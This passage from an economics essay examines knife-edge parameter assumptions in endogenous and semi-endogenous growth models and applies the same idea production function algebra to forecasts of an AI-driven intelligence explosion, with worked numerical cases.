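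Jonathan Temple had already argued for something close to the first option in *The Long-Run Implications of Growth Theories* (2003). He thinks economists often put too much emphasis on long-run outcomes and therefore pay too much attention to knife-edge assumptions. In a passage that Growiec quotes, he defends restrictive assumptions as a way to hold some things constant while studying others.

How much this helps depends on the time horizon. Suppose research effort is fixed, growth starts at 2%, and we count it as steady if it stays between 1.8% and 2.2%. Growth is then steady over a century if φ is between about 0.944 and 1.045. Over a thousand years, the range shrinks to 0.9944 to 1.0045.

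Jones has conceded much of Temple's point. He has remarked that φ = 0.95 would make little difference, and he also accepts that a model of the steady growth seen in the United States needs an equation that is only "nearly linear". Someone who believes in φ = 0.95 still has to explain why past discoveries help current researchers so much, but doesn't have to defend an exact value. The a priori objection to Romer's exponent is therefore much weaker for forecasts of a century or less.

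The empirical objection does not depend on φ being exactly 1, because Jones's post-war data count against all values near 1. Data can reject that whole range even though, as Growiec rightly says, no data could distinguish φ = 1 from values sufficiently close to it.

I think the argument that knife-edges are everywhere, and so can't help us choose between models, is half right. The presence of a knife-edge can't count against one exponential model in favour of another. But the reasons for the exact values can differ, and Groth replies that some linearity assumptions are easier to defend than others. He gives the example of oil, a non-renewable resource. The stock falls each year by exactly the amount extracted, so if people extract a constant fraction of what remains, the stock shrinks exponentially. That linear equation is simply bookkeeping. There is a fairly good reason for the exponent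 in the population equation, but so far the only reason for the one in Romer's equation for ideas has been convenience.

### Does population growth stay exponential?

Jones's argument about reproduction explains why the exponent on N should be 1, but not why b − d, the birth rate minus the death rate, should stay positive and constant.

Solow objected to the argument in 2003, in comments that Growiec quotes. He doubted that the equation was linear, because birth rates probably depend on population size and because social and environmental limits tend to produce S-shaped curves. Growiec adds that biologists use such curves for isolated animal populations, and asks whether people are so different.

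Jones says that the linear equation doesn't guarantee a positive population growth rate, and in a 2001 model of very long-run history he assumed that population growth eventually falls to zero. Population hasn't grown at a steady rate in the past either. Its growth rate rose over most of human history, then levelled off and began to decline over the last century.

Jones's equation for ideas survives all this, since it gives a growth rate whether research effort is rising, flat or falling. But the case that population explains why income has grown so steadily is weaker, because Jones himself attributes less than a fifth of post-war American growth to the workforce. The population equation, though the most believable of the four linear equations, therefore accounts for rather little of the growth that economists wanted to explain.

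### Slower or faster than exponential

If models that rely on exact parameter values are suspect, then so is a forecast of 2% growth for ever, whichever model produces it. Tom Davidson used this point in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), a report for the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The report asked whether the world economy could grow by more than 30% a year at some time before 2100. The obvious reason for doubt is that income per person has long grown steadily at about 2% a year.

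Davidson looked for a theory that would justify extending that trend. Most of the long-range forecasts he examined assumed that technology would improve at a constant rate, without explaining why. The theories that tried to explain this usually relied on a knife-edge condition without a good reason for it. He cites Growiec's 2007 theorem as a sign that the problem is general, but accepts that some mechanism could hold a parameter at the exact value required.

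Davidson put about 75% probability on the view that recent exponential growth in income ultimately comes from exponential growth in population, as in Jones's model. Since the United Nations expects population growth to slow considerably this century, that view implies slower growth in income. He also became more inclined to see the steady growth of the recent past as a temporary phase. It could be a transition from the accelerating growth of earlier history to a long slowdown, or a pause before growth accelerates again. He therefore widened the range of futures he considered plausible to include both slower and faster growth.

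The 75% is a judgement, not a calculation, and it looks rather high given Jones's accounting. But the same accounting attributes most post-war growth to trends that must end, which supports Davidson's suspicion that the steady period is temporary.

The post-war data put φ well below 1, which rules out an explosion if research effort is fixed. If growth isn't steady, it is therefore more likely to slow down than to explode, unless something other than people can keep research effort growing. Davidson thinks advanced AI might do that. Higher output could pay for more AI systems, which would find more ideas, much as higher output once fed more people.

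The models of accelerating growth that Davidson describes do not rest on knife-edge conditions, as Growiec defines them. They need increasing returns to accumulable inputs, meaning that doubling capital, technology and whatever does the work of labour more than doubles output. Growth then accelerates unless returns to research diminish very steeply. These conditions are inequalities, which a range of parameter values can satisfy. *The limits to explosive growth*, an essay from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, says that Davidson's projections draw on the "AK" model, which in its simplest form makes output exactly proportional to capital. That is a knife-edge condition, but with fixed technology it produces steady growth, not an explosion.

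Exact proportionality between output and capital would also be easier to justify if machines could do all the work. A second identical set of factories and robots would produce as much as the first, provided that land and raw materials did not run short. The same copying argument supports the population equation.

However, a small term that slows growth only at enormous values of X would remove the infinity at the end of an explosive path. It could still leave a long period of acceleration intact.

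### Putting odds on an exact value

The fact that φ = 1 is one point on a line gives it zero probability only if we spread our belief smoothly over the line. Sometimes we have a reason to give a single point a positive probability. No measurement could distinguish an exponent of exactly 2 in Newton's law of gravity from one that differed in the thirtieth decimal place. Yet 2 is a much better guess than its neighbours, because it follows from the way an influence spreads out evenly in three-dimensional space. The a priori objection to Romer is therefore only as strong as our confidence that no similar reason exists for φ to equal 1 in the production of ideas.

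Meeting Growiec's definition doesn't make a condition improbable, either. For example, requiring a number to be irrational counts as a knife-edge condition, because every irrational number has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it. But a number drawn at random from an interval is almost certain to be irrational. This makes no difference for a single point such as φ = 1, but a theorem about all possible growth models can't by itself establish how likely any of them is.

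The result of spreading belief evenly also depends on which quantity we spread it over. Someone who knows only that φ lies between −3 and 0.5, and treats every value as equally likely, would put the chance that φ is positive at 14%. With λ = 1, they could instead use 1/(1 − φ), which measures how strongly a larger research workforce raises the level of knowledge in the long run. This quantity lies between 0.25 and 2, and if all its values are equally likely, the chance that φ is positive is 57%. So we can't derive the odds that φ is positive, or the odds of a slowdown against an explosion, from ignorance alone.

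If steady growth would be a remarkable coincidence without a stabilising force, then a century and a half of fairly steady American growth is evidence that such a force exists. Davidson takes this possibility seriously. He discusses a model by the economist Pietro Peretto in which new firms spread research spending more thinly and so prevent an explosion. He finds some of its implications implausible, but it made him think exponential growth slightly more likely. He also mentions a model by Oded Galor and David Weil in which faster growth leads people to have fewer children, which slows growth again.

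But there may be less steadiness to explain than the American record suggests. Davidson notes that the trend is less striking in other rich economies. Groth and colleagues fitted their formula for slowing growth to income per person in a sample of rich countries after the Second World War, and reported a remarkably good fit. Their parameter β measures how quickly growth slows, and is zero if growth is exponential. Their estimates of it range from 0.17 for Britain to 1.43 for Germany. Given their estimated growth rates for 1951, the formula implies that over the next fifty years growth fell from 2.3% to 1.9% in Britain and from 12.4% to 1.3% in Germany. Recovery from the war explains part of Germany's slowdown, so the German estimate is poor evidence about the returns to ideas.

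## Models that keep proportional returns by spreading research over more products

In *Growth without Scale Effects*, Young (1998) answered Jones by building on a 1935 observation by the sociologist Seabury Gilfillan that inventors often solve the same problem in many different ways at about the same time. Gilfillan had found 20 ways of doing what James Watt's linkage did for the piston rod of a steam engine, and 18 radically different methods of contraception. A larger market attracts more inventors, but they may produce more kinds of contraceptive instead of improving one kind faster. Each kind then needs its own researchers to keep improving, so total research rises with the population while research per product, and therefore growth, stays the same.

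Pietro Peretto, Peter Howitt, and Elias Dinopoulos with Peter Thompson published similar models in 1998 and 1999. These second-wave models keep Romer's φ = 1 within each product but do not predict that a larger population makes the economy grow faster.

### How more people lead to more products

In Young's model, a firm needs a fixed amount of labour to bring a product to market, and more to improve it. Firms enter until profits just cover these costs. If the population doubles, the market doubles too, and existing firms briefly earn more than their costs. New firms then enter with new products until each firm's sales return to their original level. The economy ends up with twice as many products, each with as many researchers as before.

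In *Growth and Ideas*, Jones reduces these models to a few lines. Let N be the population, growing at rate n, and let s be the share of people who do research, so that L = s·N. Suppose the number of products is B = N^η. If researchers spread evenly over the products, each product has L/B of them. With λ = 1 and φ = 1, the idea production function for a single product is

Ȧ = δ·(L/B)·A, and so g_A = δ·s·N^(1−η)

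where A now stands for the quality of a typical product. People also gain from having more products to choose from. If income per person is proportional to B^v·A, where v measures the value of variety, it grows at

g = v·η·n + δ·s·N^(1−η)

When η = 1, the size of the population drops out of the second term and g = v·n + δ·s. The first term is a weak scale effect, because a growing population keeps adding products. The second term is Romer's growth rate, but with the share of people in research replacing the number of researchers. Growth continues at δ·s even if the population stops growing, and a permanent rise in the share raises growth permanently.

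In Young's own model, policy affects growth less than this formula suggests. A subsidy to all innovation raises profits, but the higher profits attract new products until there is no extra incentive to speed up research on any one of them. The subsidy increases variety but doesn't change long-run growth.

### A second exact value

Jones replies that η = 1 is as fragile an assumption as φ = 1. If η is below 1, the number of products grows more slowly than the population, so research per product rises and growth accelerates, as in Romer's model. If η is above 1, research per product shrinks and only the first term remains, so the share of people in research no longer affects long-run growth. The models need both parameters to equal exactly 1, which Jones has called a double knife-edge.

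As with φ, a small departure from η = 1 takes a long time to have a noticeable effect. Suppose the population grows by 1% a year and quality initially grows by 1.5% a year. After a century, quality grows by 1.66% a year if η = 0.9 and by 1.36% if η = 1.1.

The assumption that η = 1 is also better justified than Romer's assumption that φ = 1. Jones notes that η follows from how people create products. If L researchers add L·B^γ new products a year, the number of products eventually grows in proportion to N^(1/(1−γ)), so η equals 1 when γ is zero, meaning that launching a product takes the same amount of labour however many already exist. In *Resetting the Innovation Clock*, Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026) cite two findings that support something close to this. Peter Klenow and Huiyu Li found that revenue per American firm rises with productivity, which suggests that the cost of starting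 a firm rises with it, as it would if starting a firm took a fixed amount of labour. Christopher Laincz and Peretto found that the number of American firms grows with the population and that research workers per firm are roughly stable. But such data can only show that η is near 1, and they give no similar reason for φ = 1 within each product.

Li (2002), in *Growth and scale effects*, argued that more realistic models need even more exact values. In his model some researchers invent new products and others improve existing ones, and each group's discoveries affect how hard the other group's work is. On a steady path, the growth rates of the number of products (g_B) and of their quality (g_A) must satisfy two equations:

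n = a₁·g_B + b₁·g_A

n = a₂·g_B + b₂·g_A

The coefficients a₁ and b₁ measure how quickly inventing a product gets harder as products become more numerous and better. The coefficients a₂ and b₂ do the same for improving a product. If the two equations are independent, they determine both growth rates, which then depend only on population growth and the coefficients, as in Jones's model. Policy can change long-run growth only if the two equations are the same, which requires a₁ = a₂ and b₁ = b₂. The second-wave models meet this condition by setting both a's to 1 and both b's to 0. Each equation then reduces to n = g_B, and neither determines g_A.

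Research can give a computer a faster chip, a larger memory or a flatter screen, and different people may work on each. Li shows that with k such kinds of research, endogenous growth needs at least k exact conditions. He leaves the second-wave theorists a way to respond. Firms choose how much effort to spend on learning from other people's research, so the coefficients depend partly on incentives. Some economic force might therefore push the coefficients towards the required values, though Li did not identify one.

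### Attempts to do without exact values

Dalgaard and Kreiner (2003), in *Endogenous Growth*, argue that the knife-edge comes from how economists write the equation. Growth can continue with a constant population if the growth rate of knowledge approaches some positive number as knowledge accumulates. Returns to knowledge may rise or fall as the growth rate approaches that number.

Their example turns on the elasticity of substitution between knowledge and researchers, which measures how easily one can replace the other. The standard idea production function sets this elasticity to exactly 1, and they see no particular reason for that value either. If it is 2, for example, their equation becomes

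Ȧ = (√(a·A) + √(b·L))², and so g = (√a + √(b·L/A))²

where a and b are constants. With a fixed number of researchers, L/A shrinks as knowledge accumulates and growth slows, but it never falls below a. Any elasticity above 1 gives the same result, while any elasticity below 1 makes long-run growth depend on population growth, as Jones says. Dalgaard and Kreiner doubt that economists could ever measure which case is true.

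The example has two weaknesses. If L is zero, the equation still gives Ȧ = a·A, so knowledge grows exponentially with nobody doing research. The equation also assumes that doubling both knowledge and researchers exactly doubles the flow of ideas, so it still depends on an exact value, now that of the outer exponent. If that exponent is 1.8 instead of 2, the flow is proportional to A^0.9 for large A, and growth with a constant population fades away again.

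Peretto (2018), in *Robust endogenous growth*, allows output to rise more than proportionally with knowledge and still gets steady growth for what he calls a "thick set" of parameter values. Massari and Peretto (2026), in *Super-robust endogenous growth*, extend the result to decreasing returns and explain the mechanism. If doubling the knowledge inside firms more than doubles output, profits rise quickly and attract new firms. Each existing firm's market share then shrinks, which reduces its payoff from further improvement. Entry continues until the returns to innovation within a firm are constant. If returns are decreasing, entry adjusts in the other direction.

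A stabilising force like this would make steady growth unsurprising. Growiec's theorem suggests that the form of the equations must still meet some exact condition, but the condition no longer concerns how strongly knowledge raises output.

Massari and Peretto also test the model. If returns to firms' knowledge are increasing, an economy far from its long-run growth rate should return to it more slowly than one nearby. If they are decreasing, it should return faster. In data from a panel of countries since the industrial revolution, they find evidence of increasing returns. This contradicts the usual assumption of exact proportionality, but the estimate depends on their model describing entry correctly.

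### Fifty years of American research

The best-known test is Ha and Howitt's *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D* (2006, published in a journal in 2007). Jones had shown that the number of researchers rose while productivity growth did not. Ha and Howitt looked instead at the growth rate of the number of researchers. In the five countries Jones studied, it averaged 4.7% a year between 1950 and 2000 but fell by more than two-thirds over the period. In Jones's model, productivity growth should eventually have fallen too. But American productivity growth averaged 1.4% and had no significant trend, slowing until about 1975 and then picking up.

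The second-wave models need only a steady share of resources going to research. The United States spent between 2.1% and 2.9% of GDP on research and development in every year from 1957 to 2000.

Ha and Howitt then tested for cointegration. Two drifting series are cointegrated if some fixed combination of them does not drift. Jones's model implies that the logarithms of research effort and productivity are cointegrated, but they found no such combination with any of three measures of research effort. The second-wave models imply that research per product does not drift, and all seven of Ha and Howitt's measures of it passed the test.

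They also fitted both models to the early part of the data and used them to forecast the rest. The semi-endogenous model's error, averaged over twelve versions of the exercise, was almost twice the other model's, because it kept predicting a slowdown that had not arrived by 2000. When fitted to the whole period, though, neither model did much better than a straight line.

These results support the second-wave models less than they seem to. Failing to find a relationship in fifty years of data does not show that none exists, as Ha and Howitt accept, and Jones's model can take decades to reach its long-run growth rate. The results also depend on how research effort is measured. Research spending relative to GDP had no significant trend, but the share of workers doing research rose substantially. In the second-wave models, more products can offset the effect of a larger population but not the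 effect of a larger share of people in research, so the rise in that share should have raised growth.

Removing space and defence research, which made up more than half of the total in some years, reverses the comparison of trends. Civilian research spending rose steadily as a share of GDP, contrary to the second-wave models, while the growth rate of civilian researchers had no significant downward trend. But the cointegration tests still found no relationship that Jones's model requires, and its forecasts were still about twice as far off as those of the second-wave models. Ha and Howitt prefer to include military research because much of the modern computer and aircraft industries came from it. That is reasonable, but the conclusion from the trends then depends on how much military research adds to civilian productivity.

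Other studies of the period mostly supported the second wave. Marios Zachariadis found that American industries that spent a larger share of their output on research between 1963 and 1988 had more patents and faster productivity growth. Hulya Ulku estimated returns to knowledge in 41 countries between 1981 and 1997 and got a φ of almost exactly 1.

### When a product runs out of improvements

Evidence from individual products fits the second-wave models much less well. Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two co-authors found in 2020 that even within a single technology, steady improvement has required more and more researchers. If φ were 1 within each product, a constant number of researchers would have been enough.

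Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues accept this finding but change the model so that a firm improves its product until it runs out of ideas, and a newcomer with a different product eventually replaces it. For example, film cameras developed from simple boxes into complex reflex cameras. When little remained to improve, digital cameras replaced them, and firms could work on sensors and software instead. In this model, ideas get harder to find for every product, but the economy always has some products that are still easy to improve.

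Aghion and colleagues chose four parameters to reproduce four facts from American data, including 2% growth in consumption per person. With these values, added variety contributes 0.33 percentage points of that growth and better quality contributes 1.67. If population growth fell from 1% to zero, growth in consumption per person would fall only to 1.78%, whereas in Jones's model it would eventually fall to zero. Because the parameters were chosen to fit the facts, the calculation illustrates the model but does not test it.

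Research subsidies in this model can raise or lower long-run growth, depending on what they fund. A 10% subsidy for improving existing products raises it by almost half a percentage point. The same subsidy for inventing new products lowers it by 0.43 percentage points, because it attracts competitors and makes improvements less profitable. Subsidising both equally has no effect on long-run growth.

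The model depends on Aghion and colleagues' assumption that a new product's quality starts at a fixed fraction of the current average, 87% in their example. If new products always started from the same absolute level, each replacement would lose the old product's improvements, and growth would again depend on population. Aghion and colleagues cite evidence that later generations of American factories start out more productive than earlier ones. This supports the idea that newcomers learn from their predecessors, but not that their starting quality rises in exact proportion to the average. The model therefore still assumes proportionality, but between products rather than within them, where Bloom's data contradicted it.

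### The gains from making fewer things

Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford, found a different problem in *Endogenous Growth and Excess Variety* (2025), which he summarises in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*. He points out that if spreading researchers over more products slows growth, concentrating them on fewer products must speed it up. Almost all second-wave models imply that the gain would be enormous.

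In Jones's simplified version, quality growth with a fixed number of researchers is δ·L/B, where B is the number of products. Halving the number of products therefore doubles quality growth, but causes a one-off loss of variety. We can illustrate the sizes of these effects with quality growth of 1.67% a year and v equal to a third, both from Aghion and colleagues' example.

| Products kept | Immediate fall in income | Speed of improvement | Time until income overtakes its old path |
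|---|---|---|---|
| half | 21% | 2 times as fast | 14 years |
| a tenth | 54% | 10 times as fast | 5 years |
| a hundredth | 78% | 100 times as fast | 11 months |

A larger cut in the number of products brings a net gain sooner. If the number could shrink smoothly towards zero and researchers could switch between products instantly, output could become infinite arbitrarily soon. Neither condition holds in real economies, but Trammell argues that the gains from a much narrower range of products remain huge even with some friction.

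Firms would not make this cut on their own, because each inventor needs a monopoly on something new to recover the cost of research. But a government, a large company or a charity could have paid for research on a few products at any time. It is hard to believe that nobody noticed such an opportunity for centuries. *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026), a Stanford working paper, calculates that, under standard assumptions, permanently returning to the variety of goods available in early modern times would be worth about as much as multiplying everyone's consumption by 100.

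Peretto's robust models do not help here. Davidson had already noticed that the 2018 version usually implies a finite-time singularity if the number of products and total research effort are both fixed. Trammell thinks Peretto's versions avoid the knife-edge objection but make the gains from reducing variety even more extreme.

The models and the calculation above assume that enough of the old products can make up for missing ones. One objection is that this isn't always true, since no quantity of candles can do what an antibiotic does. Trammell considers dropping the assumption, but then the value of each further increase in variety tends to rise as people get enough of existing goods. Steady growth would also require that people start out worse at making each new product than the last, or that later products cost more to launch, by just the right amount. He finds this rather ad hoc and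 close to another knife-edge.

### Two ways out, and what they imply for automation

Trammell's first solution is to assume that adding researchers to a single product has severely diminishing returns, so concentrating research on a few products would achieve little. Young's original model has this property, and Trammell says it is the only second-wave model that avoided the problem. The labour a firm needs in Young's model is proportional to e^(μ·q), where q is the new quality divided by the old and μ is a constant. The same percentage improvement takes the same amount of labour at every level of quality, so φ is still 1. But if μ is 10, a 10% improvement takes 2.7 times as much labour as no improvement, a 20% improvement takes 7.4 times as much, and doubling quality takes 22,000 times as much. Aghion and colleagues go further and cap how fast any product can improve, a change they made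 after Trammell and Jones pointed out the problem.

Trammell finds some such limit believable, since perhaps no research team, however large, could double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes. *The Extreme Inefficiency* calls the assumption of severely diminishing returns empirically questionable and adds that this assumption almost rules out scale effects by itself. If adding many more researchers hardly speeds up the improvement of a product, growth would not have accelerated with the population even if the number of products had never changed. The paper therefore concludes that spreading research over more products is not the main reason growth has failed to accelerate.

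If there is a limit to how fast technology can improve, full automation leads to a Type I explosion rather than a faster one that ends in a singularity. Robots that build robots make output grow exponentially even with fixed technology. Better technology makes them multiply faster, but their growth rate can rise at most exponentially, so output grows at most double-exponentially. Suppose the number of robots initially grows by 10% a year and their efficiency can improve by at most 2% a year. Growth can then reach about 20% a year after 35 years and 74% after a century, however many automated researchers there are.

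The other option, which Trammell considers much less plausible, is to accept the models' implication that economic growth has been extraordinarily inefficient all along, with inventors spending most of their effort on slightly different versions of existing things. Automated researchers could then produce extremely fast growth just by coordinating on a narrow range of products. They would not need to copy themselves, build anything, or be smarter or more numerous than the human researchers of several generations ago.

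His best guess is that most of the fall in progress per researcher comes from ideas getting harder to find, as Jones says. But he worries that people who forecast the effects of AI, including himself and Davidson, have relied almost entirely on semi-endogenous models, partly because Jones shares their interest in AI. In those models, enough automation of production and research leads to a finite-time singularity. If the second-wave models are right instead, the explosion could be considerably slower, or it could begin with far less automation.

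## What changes when AI systems do the research

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The philosophers Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, and Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, quote the passage and ask what kind of growth Good's conclusion would require.

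Feedback alone isn't enough to cause an explosion. Suppose each improvement from one machine to the next is half the size of the previous improvement. Every machine is then better than the last, but the total improvement never exceeds twice the first one.

In the idea production function, if A measures the quality of AI software and research effort is fixed, growth explodes only if φ is above 1. Good gave no reason to think that it is, so the knife-edge critique defeats this form of his argument.

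The philosopher David Chalmers tried to supply the missing reason in 2010. His "proportionality thesis" holds that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. This amounts to assuming that φ is at least 1. Chalmers argued that Alan Turing was only a little more capable than the average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that a single observation from the earliest days of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries, can't show that the proportion holds through many rounds of improvement. He also doubts that Turing's advantage as a designer was small.

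But Good's argument is about how capable each designer is, not how many there are. If better software also means more researchers, research effort is no longer fixed.

### A precedent in population history

For most of human history, knowledge and the number of people who could add to it grew together. In Jones's illustration, a small prehistoric population takes 1,000 years to find a new idea. The idea raises output, so more children survive, and the population grows until the limited supply of land pushes income back down to subsistence. The larger population then needs only 800 years to find the next idea.

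A little algebra shows why this can accelerate even when φ is below 1. Suppose output is A·L^(1−α), where α is land's share of output and the amount of land is fixed. Income per person is then A·L^(−α). If it always returns to subsistence, the population must grow in proportion to A^(1/α). Putting that into the idea production function gives

Ȧ = constant × A^(φ + λ/α)

The combined exponent, m = φ + λ/α, is the total power of A in its own growth equation. If land's share α is 1/3, λ is 0.5 and φ is 0, then m is 1.5 and growth accelerates, even though past discoveries don't make each researcher more productive.

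Economists have built several versions of this story. In a 1988 model by Ronald Lee, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the logarithm of the population, and the population grows faster the further income rises above subsistence. Lee's equations have an exact solution in which the growth rate of income eventually grows exponentially, a Type I explosion. Jones notes that Lee assumed φ = 1 to get this solution, but that the same kind of result is possible without that assumption. Michael Kremer found in 1993 that over the past million years the population had grown at a rate roughly proportional to its size. In 2001 Jones put φ below 1, added more realistic birth and death rates, and solved the model numerically. The model reproduced the long acceleration of growth and its levelling off in the twentieth century.

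The acceleration ended because people started having fewer children once they became rich enough. This weakened the feedback in which higher output led to a larger population and so to more researchers. In Davidson's terms, labour stopped being an accumulable input, which it had been for most of the past 10,000 years.

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of population figures. The curve implied that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026 (recounted in Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *The Singularity Has a Distribution*). Thorstad notes that the United Nations expects the population to level off at around 11 billion, and he treats von Foerster's forecast as a warning against extrapolating from any period of fast growth. The warning is a good one, but the same history shows that growth can accelerate for thousands of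 years with φ below 1, as long as the number of researchers keeps rising in response to what they discover.

### How better software adds researchers

The number of AI researchers doesn't depend on how many children people have. Once AI systems can do a researcher's job, their number depends on how much computing power ("compute") is available and how much of it each system needs. Ord writes this as

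L = C·A

where C is the compute devoted to research and A is the efficiency of the software, meaning how much research labour a unit of compute supplies. If researchers find a way to run the same system on half the compute, they can run twice as many copies on the same machines. Ray Solomonoff and Hans Moravec, two early writers on AI, had already used the same idea for AI systems that design faster chips.

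Substituting C·A for L in the idea production function gives

Ȧ = δ·(C·A)^λ·A^φ = δ·C^λ·A^(φ+λ)

The combined exponent is now m = φ + λ. With a fixed amount of compute, the three regimes are the same as for a fixed number of human researchers, except that m replaces φ. Growth slows if m is below 1, holds steady if it equals 1 and explodes if it is above 1.

Doubling A doubles efficiency and therefore the number of researchers, which multiplies the flow of improvements by 2^λ. The larger stock of knowledge multiplies the flow again, by 2^φ. The flow has to double for A to keep growing at the same percentage rate, so growth speeds up only if 2^(φ+λ) is more than 2.

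Since β = 1 − φ, the threshold φ + λ = 1 is the same as λ = β, or λ/β = 1. At this threshold, two effects of better software balance. It adds researchers, which speeds up growth, and it leaves harder problems, which slows growth down.

Jones's data count against any φ near 1, which is enough to rule out an explosion with a fixed research effort. When AI does the research, φ only has to exceed 1 − λ, so evidence against a φ near 1 no longer rules out an explosion. But if λ is no greater than 1, φ must still be positive, so each researcher must find more improvements as knowledge accumulates. If AI software had the same returns as the whole post-war economy, where 1 − φ was about 3λ, m would be 1 − 2λ, which is well below 1. An explosion therefore requires better returns in software. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports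 central estimates of λ/β between 1.2 and 1.9 for AI research, with a lot of uncertainty.

Chan and colleagues call λ/β the "returns to research effort" and write it as r, as do Li and colleagues. Ord uses r for the combined exponent, m. The two numbers are always on the same side of 1, but they usually differ. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, for example, λ/β is 1.4 and m is 1.2. A reader who mistook 1.4 for the combined exponent would calculate half the correct time to the singularity. The confusion is easy to miss when β is close to 1, because the two numbers are then nearly equal. Li and colleagues illustrate their model with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes both numbers about 1.39.

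### Two worked cases

Suppose AI systems do all the research, compute is fixed, and software efficiency starts out growing at a continuous rate of 100% a year (A would multiply by about 2.7 in a year if that rate stayed constant). The formulas from the case of fixed research effort still apply, with m in place of φ.

If λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, then φ is 0.5 and m is 1.2. The singularity comes after

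t* = 1/((m − 1)·g₀) = 1/(0.2 × 1) = 5 years

If λ = 0.5 and β = 0.7, then φ is 0.3 and m is 0.8. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−0.2), or about 0.87, so five doublings halve it.

| Year | Efficiency, m = 1.2 (start = 1) | Growth rate, m = 1.2 | Efficiency, m = 0.8 (start = 1) | Growth rate, m = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 125% | 2.5 | 83% |
| 2 | 13 | 167% | 5.4 | 71% |
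| 3 | 98 | 250% | 10 | 63% |
| 4 | 3,125 | 500% | 19 | 56% |
| 5 | infinite | infinite | 32 | 50% |

Returns to knowledge are below 1 in both columns, so neither path would explode if the number of researchers were fixed. With φ = 0.5, growth would then fall from 100% to 29% after five years instead of becoming infinite.

The two paths differ only modestly in the first year. Most of the explosion comes near the end. At m = 1.2, efficiency takes about 3.7 years to grow a thousandfold, then grows without limit over the remaining 1.3 years.

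Progress is also fast with m = 0.8, as software becomes 32 times as efficient in five years. It could be much faster if replacing people with AI systems immediately multiplies research effort by ten. With λ = 0.5, growth would then jump from 100% to 316% a year. It would decline afterward, as before, but take about 3.4 years to return to 100%. By then, software would be about 300 times as efficient as at the start, compared with about 13 times without the jump.

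A tenfold jump may be modest. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading AI company's compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, once AI systems work at expert level and cost about as much to run as they do today. Such companies employ thousands of researchers. A company wouldn't switch to AI researchers all at once, and a λ estimated from gradual changes may not hold for such a large change. Still, an AI loop below the threshold can produce several years of extraordinary progress.

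### When compute grows as well

So far the amount of compute has been fixed. Suppose instead that it grows at a constant rate c, because companies keep buying chips. The number of AI researchers, C·A, then grows at c + g, where g is the growth rate of efficiency. In Jones's model, growth settles at λ/β times the growth rate of the research workforce. Using c + g for that rate gives

g = λ·(c + g)/β, and so g* = λc/(β − λ)

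as long as λ is below β. Below the threshold, growing compute therefore replaces the slowdown with steady exponential growth. Trammell and Korinek find the same threshold, φ = 1 − λ, and a formula of the same form, in a model where research depends on machinery that accumulates as the economy grows.

With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.7, g* is 2.5 times c. If compute grows by 40% a year, software efficiency can keep growing by 100% a year, the rate at which it started. If human researchers did the work and their number grew by 40% a year, efficiency growth would settle at only 29%. AI researchers do better because every gain in efficiency adds to the workforce. But this growth still depends on the supply of new chips. If compute stops growing, efficiency returns to the path on which its growth fades.

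The steady rate becomes very high close to the threshold. With λ = 0.5, β = 0.51 and compute growing by 40% a year, it would be 2,000% a year. Growth would approach that rate slowly, but starting from 100% a year, it would reach about 560% after ten years. This path never produces a singularity, but most people would call it an explosion. So which side of the threshold the model falls on matters less when compute is growing quickly.

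Above the threshold, more compute brings the singularity closer. With m = 1.2 and compute growing by 40% a year, t* falls from 5 years to about 3.1.

### Explosion no longer needs an exact value

An explosion driven by AI researchers requires only that φ exceed a threshold, which is 0.3 if λ is 0.7. A small error in either number changes the kind of growth only if φ is already close to 0.3. With fixed compute, exponential growth is again the knife-edge case, since it requires φ to be exactly 0.3. The a priori form of Jones's objection therefore counts against a forecast that self-improving AI will keep growing at a constant rate on a fixed stock of chips, but not against a forecast of an explosion.

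An explosion can occur over a range of values of m, but that doesn't make it likely, because the actual value may lie outside that range. Even if m is above the threshold, the explosion could be far off. With m = 1.001 and growth starting at 100% a year, the singularity would be 1,000 years away.

Li and colleagues study this problem in a model where improvements arrive at random instead of smoothly. An explosion is still certain if λ/β is above 1 and impossible otherwise, but its date is now random. If someone is unsure of the exponents and gives reasonable weight to values just above the threshold, the average waiting time is infinite, even if they know an explosion will eventually happen. The barely explosive cases take so long that they dominate the average.

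The boundary is also less sharp if the feedback does not follow a power law. Ord considers a case in which A measures the number of AI researchers and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of their total number, perhaps because they learn a little from one another. Then

Ȧ = k·A·log A

where k is a constant. Growth keeps accelerating but never reaches infinity in finite time. Lee's population model behaves in much the same way. With a power law, by contrast, growth that is faster than exponential always ends in a singularity. Ord still regards the logarithmic case as narrow, because a slight tendency for ideas to get harder to find, or for researchers to duplicate one another's work, could easily remove it.

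### Does the fact that ideas get harder to find prevent an explosion?

Thorstad doubts that the general intelligence of self-improving AI will grow at an accelerating rate until it is far beyond the human level, and he gives five reasons. One is that good ideas become harder to find, which he supports with examples from several fields. American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, but growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Chip makers kept doubling the power of their hardware about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but research productivity fell eighteenfold, so they had to spend far more on research to keep up that pace.

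Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same problem. They may have better memories and learn faster than humans, but the easy discoveries run out no matter who is looking for them. Even a small decline in research productivity becomes a large one over many rounds of self-improvement.

All of this can be true while growth accelerates. Thorstad says in a footnote that his claim is about what a fixed amount of research input produces, not how much input AI systems will supply. In this report's notation, his evidence supports β > 0, but preventing an explosion requires β > λ, or β = λ for steady growth.

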